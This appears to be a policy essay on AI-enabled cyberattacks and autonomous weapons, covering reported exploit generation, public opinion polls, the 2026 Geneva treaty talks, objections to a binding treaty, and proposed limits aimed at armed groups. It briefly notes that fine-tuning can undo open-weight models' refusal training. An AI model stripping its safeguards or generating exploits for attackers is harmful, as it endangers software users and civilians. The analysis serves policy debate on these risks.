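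In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The AI located each weakness from the fix. Faster repairs therefore help most if users receive them quickly, and old systems in hospitals or water companies may wait months.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, argues attackers will gain more from AI because defenders can't yet use it as freely. This is plausible, because an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the victim's server, whereas a company that lets an agent change its own live systems risks causing the damage it wants to prevent. The attackers' advantage may shrink as defenders learn which jobs they can safely give to AI.

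Early evidence from real attacks suggests that attackers have gained speed more than new abilities. In September and again in early November, officials said they had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of weaknesses that software makers were finding. On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The report does not establish how many of these attacks would have happened without AI, because the count includes attacks by existing criminals who switched to it.

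## Opinion surveys, treaty talks and proposed limits

Surveys can measure how many people want limits on autonomous weapons, but not how dangerous the weapons are. Few respondents know, for example, how often recognition software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

In the best-known poll, the polling company Ipsos questioned people in 26 countries in December 2018 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Of those questioned, 61% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Opposition was also 61% when the poll was repeated in 28 countries two years later. In 2018 two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, a moral objection that would remain even if the software became more accurate. Both polls predate the reported killings near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, so opinion may have changed since.

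Public opposition has some legal relevance. The Martens clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers a case, and campaigners cite polls as evidence of that conscience. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested how firm the opposition was among Americans. They became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they feared that other countries or non-state actors would do so, and much more supportive of using them to protect American troops. By warning about terrorists, sceptics may therefore increase support for the weapons they want to restrict.

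### A week in Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The convention dates from 1980 and has five protocols, each restricting one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Adding a protocol on autonomous weapons requires consensus, so any member can block it.

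In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries said in September 2025 that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and that more than 70 said so a year later. The experts agreed on a final set of elements in September 2026. But NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards from the text.

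Treaty supporters then had two timetables to choose from. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol the same year. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. The United States wanted five more years of work on a non-binding document.

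The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally, according to the Politico and NPR reports summarised in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the midpoint, the campaigners published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more loosely, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. Either way, they were a large majority, but a majority was not enough under the consensus rule.

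Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate became weaker:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol", an "instrument" or several "instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
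| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold favours a treaty, and his account depends partly on what delegates told him because the decisive meetings took place behind closed doors. But other evidence supports the last step. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that treaty supporters gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

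The experts will now draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It is a step in that the experts previously had to formulate only elements of an instrument and must now write the instrument. But the United States had already written in 2024 that the old mandate pointed "towards the ultimate goal of producing an instrument", so it conceded little. Any state can also block the result in 2028.

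Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, where they would not need Russian or American consent. Other governments did this for the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. But Russia, the United States and China have never joined either, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

### The case against a binding treaty

The fullest statement of the opponents' reasons is an American working paper of 4 November, which Edwards (2026) quotes at length in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The United States argues that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. An army may not deliberately attack civilians or use a weapon indiscriminately, whether a soldier or software selects the target. The United States also argues that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce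 the risk to civilians.

The point about existing law is correct but incomplete. The Red Cross replies that this law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). For example, the law requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but does not set a maximum time or area for a drone to search without supervision. Two governments could both accept this requirement and still disagree about whether a particular drone meets it.

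It is also plausible that some autonomous weapons spare civilians. A missile that corrects its course may avoid hitting the house next to its target. But autonomous weapons have mostly been used away from civilians, against missiles, radars and warships, so their record is weak evidence of the risk to civilians from a drone that searches for and attacks vehicles in a town.

The American paper also argues that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes. This is an advantage, since treaty amendments can take years. But a government can weaken a voluntary rule just as quickly. The United States ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 in June.

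Another American objection is that a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, which would create separate legal regimes. An army that kept its human checks might then fight one that had none. This is a good reason for a government to hesitate before ratifying, but a weaker reason to prevent others from negotiating, since no state has to join the resulting treaty.

Russia also maintains that existing law is sufficient, and argued in a 2024 paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Several of these countries face a well-armed neighbour. France took a middle position, favouring a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

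In 2023 the State Department argued that treaty talks were "likely to fail" while states disagreed fundamentally about what they wanted (Breaking Defense, 2023). The November conference is consistent with that prediction, though the United States contributed to the failure.

### What a rule on human control would change

A binding rule could limit how long and how far a weapon searches, require a working abort button, and forbid attacks on people without a human decision. These limits would address part of the sceptics' claim by reducing loss of control in the weak sense. A rule that a person must approve each shot would also interrupt a flash war if both sides obeyed it.

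The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, leaves out much of the problem. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This definition excludes targeting software, so an officer could still spend only 20 seconds approving each name. It also excludes an AI agent that breaks into an ally's database, because the agent attacks nothing in the military sense. Preventing loss of control in the strong sense therefore requires other safeguards, chiefly limits on what agents can access.

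Checking compliance would be difficult too. Inspectors can count tanks under a tank treaty, but the same drone can fly with or without human approval depending on its software. States would mainly check themselves, through the legal reviews many already have to carry out on new weapons. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objects that the draft presented such measures as "in addition to" states' legal obligations, which could make an existing duty look optional.

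A treaty could require each weapon to keep a secure record of who approved an attack and when. Investigators could then tell whether a strike was piloted or autonomous, which nobody could do in Libya. But the army would have to hand over the records, and a drone that explodes destroys its record unless it has already transmitted a copy. Armies would also refuse to reveal data that would help an enemy jam or deceive their weapons.

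If the drone maker's account is true, the test near Bakhmut breached Ukraine's own policy, which gives some idea of how far a rule restrains an army at war. A treaty would add pressure from other governments, but it would not remove the military need that led to the breach.

A human-control rule does even less to limit the spread of AI weapons, because it binds states but not terrorists. The prospect of breaking another international law will not deter a group that plans to murder civilians. The rule could still help indirectly, because armed groups would have fewer autonomous weapons to buy, steal or copy if fewer states built them. A treaty could also forbid states to supply these weapons to armed groups.

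That last provision would target an important source of weapons, since state sponsors have supplied many of armed groups' most capable drones. But a legal duty does not always stop sponsors from supplying arms. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo on the Houthis in 2015, and United Nations investigators later found missile and drone parts of Iranian origin in Yemen.

### Limits aimed at armed groups

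Some proposals deal with the spread of AI weapons directly. They would bind different people, and governments would have to check compliance in different ways:

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Extend Security Council Resolution 1540 to AI-enabled weapons | All UN member states, which would have to control people and companies on their territory | National reports to a UN committee, without routine inspections |
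| Export and chip controls | Manufacturers, exporters and resellers in participating countries | Customs records, customer checks and serial numbers from captured drones |
| Separate the onboard processor from the firing circuit | Arms manufacturers, and armies that alter their products | Examination of production models and captured weapons |
| Limit the alteration of open-weight models for violence | Developers, hosting sites and anyone who alters a model | Searches of public hosting sites and, after an arrest, of a suspect's computer |

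Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004, is the closest existing model. It requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and to control related materials, exports and borders. It covers drones only if they are specially designed to deliver such weapons, for example by spraying nerve agent, so it does not cover a drone that selects its own target but carries an ordinary explosive.

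An extension would need the votes of nine of the Security Council's 15 members, not the consent of all 128 members of the Geneva convention. Any of the five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, could veto it, but those two might be more willing to accept a rule that restricts terrorists than one that restricts their own armies. Part of the duty already exists, because Resolution 2370 of 2017 calls on states to keep drones and their components from terrorists. The extension would mainly add a detailed obligation to pass and enforce domestic laws.

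The main objection is that the model was designed for rare materials. A government can license a few laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but not everyone who owns a hobby drone and a computer. Poorer states would find such a law hardest to enforce. The definition of a non-state actor would also cause problems. Resolution 1540 covers anyone who acts without a state's lawful authority, so a country under attack would have to authorise the volunteer workshops that build its drones. Governments that arm rebels abroad would want an exception. Ukraine reportedly sent drones and operators to a Syrian rebel group, and the great powers have armed such groups for decades.

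Export controls could make the mass drone attacks that Stuart Russell fears less likely, but they would do little to stop an attack with five drones. Suppose sellers had to report every order of 20 or more drone processors. A group that wanted 100 could evade the rule by placing ten orders of ten with different resellers, but a group that wanted 10,000 would need a thousand such orders, and somebody would probably notice. This fits the view of O'Neill and his colleagues at RUSI that very large numbers of drones leave a significant footprint.

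Small processors are hard to restrict. Western governments have limited sales of advanced electronics to Russia since 2022, yet investigators found Nvidia computers in the drones over Zaporizhzhia. The better-known American controls on data-centre chips would not have helped, because a drone needs only a small processor to run already-trained software. Those controls matter more for limiting who can train or run the largest models, including those that are good at hacking.

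Legitimate buyers would bear much of the burden of tighter controls, because the same small computers go into farm machines, factory robots and student projects. Ukraine's drone makers also rely heavily on imported parts, so a general restriction could hurt Ukraine as much as Russia. Exemptions for trusted buyers would reduce this burden but would give smugglers another route. International coordination is also difficult. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export lists, works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes.

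A rule about wiring would be intended to make remotely piloted weapons hard to convert into autonomous ones. If the computer that recognises objects has no connection to the firing circuit, new software alone cannot make the weapon autonomous. A person must send the firing signal through a separate channel. The idea makes most sense for drones that drop grenades or fire guns. An inspector could trace the circuit in a sample of the product.

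Many attack drones, however, simply fly into the target and explode on impact. Whoever controls the steering therefore chooses the target, even if the processor never touches the firing circuit. The rule would have to require a human signal to arm the explosive after the drone had found a particular target. An enemy who jammed the radio could then prevent the attack, and Ukraine and Russia adopted automatic guidance largely to defeat jamming. A state under attack would give up a useful weapon for a safeguard that its opponent might ignore. A terrorist who builds his own drone could leave the safeguard out, so the rule would mainly prevent groups from converting weapons they had bought or captured.

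Limits on altering open-weight models face a different difficulty, because a person can alter a model at home without anyone knowing. Developers can forbid violent uses in their licences, but this will not deter terrorists. They can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo this with a little further training, and some models, such as GLM-5.2, refuse few requests to begin with.

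Hosting sites could take down models openly adapted for attacks, which would at least make ready-made versions harder to find. But recognition software for a weapon can look exactly like software for counting traffic, since both distinguish lorries from cars. A broad ban on altering models would therefore also apply to ordinary engineers, security researchers and Ukrainians who train models on pictures of Russian tanks. A ban only on alterations made with intent to commit violence would spare them, but police would have to prove the intent. Such a ban could still let police arrest a plotter before he obtains explosives, although many countries already punish preparation for terrorism whatever tools the plotter uses.
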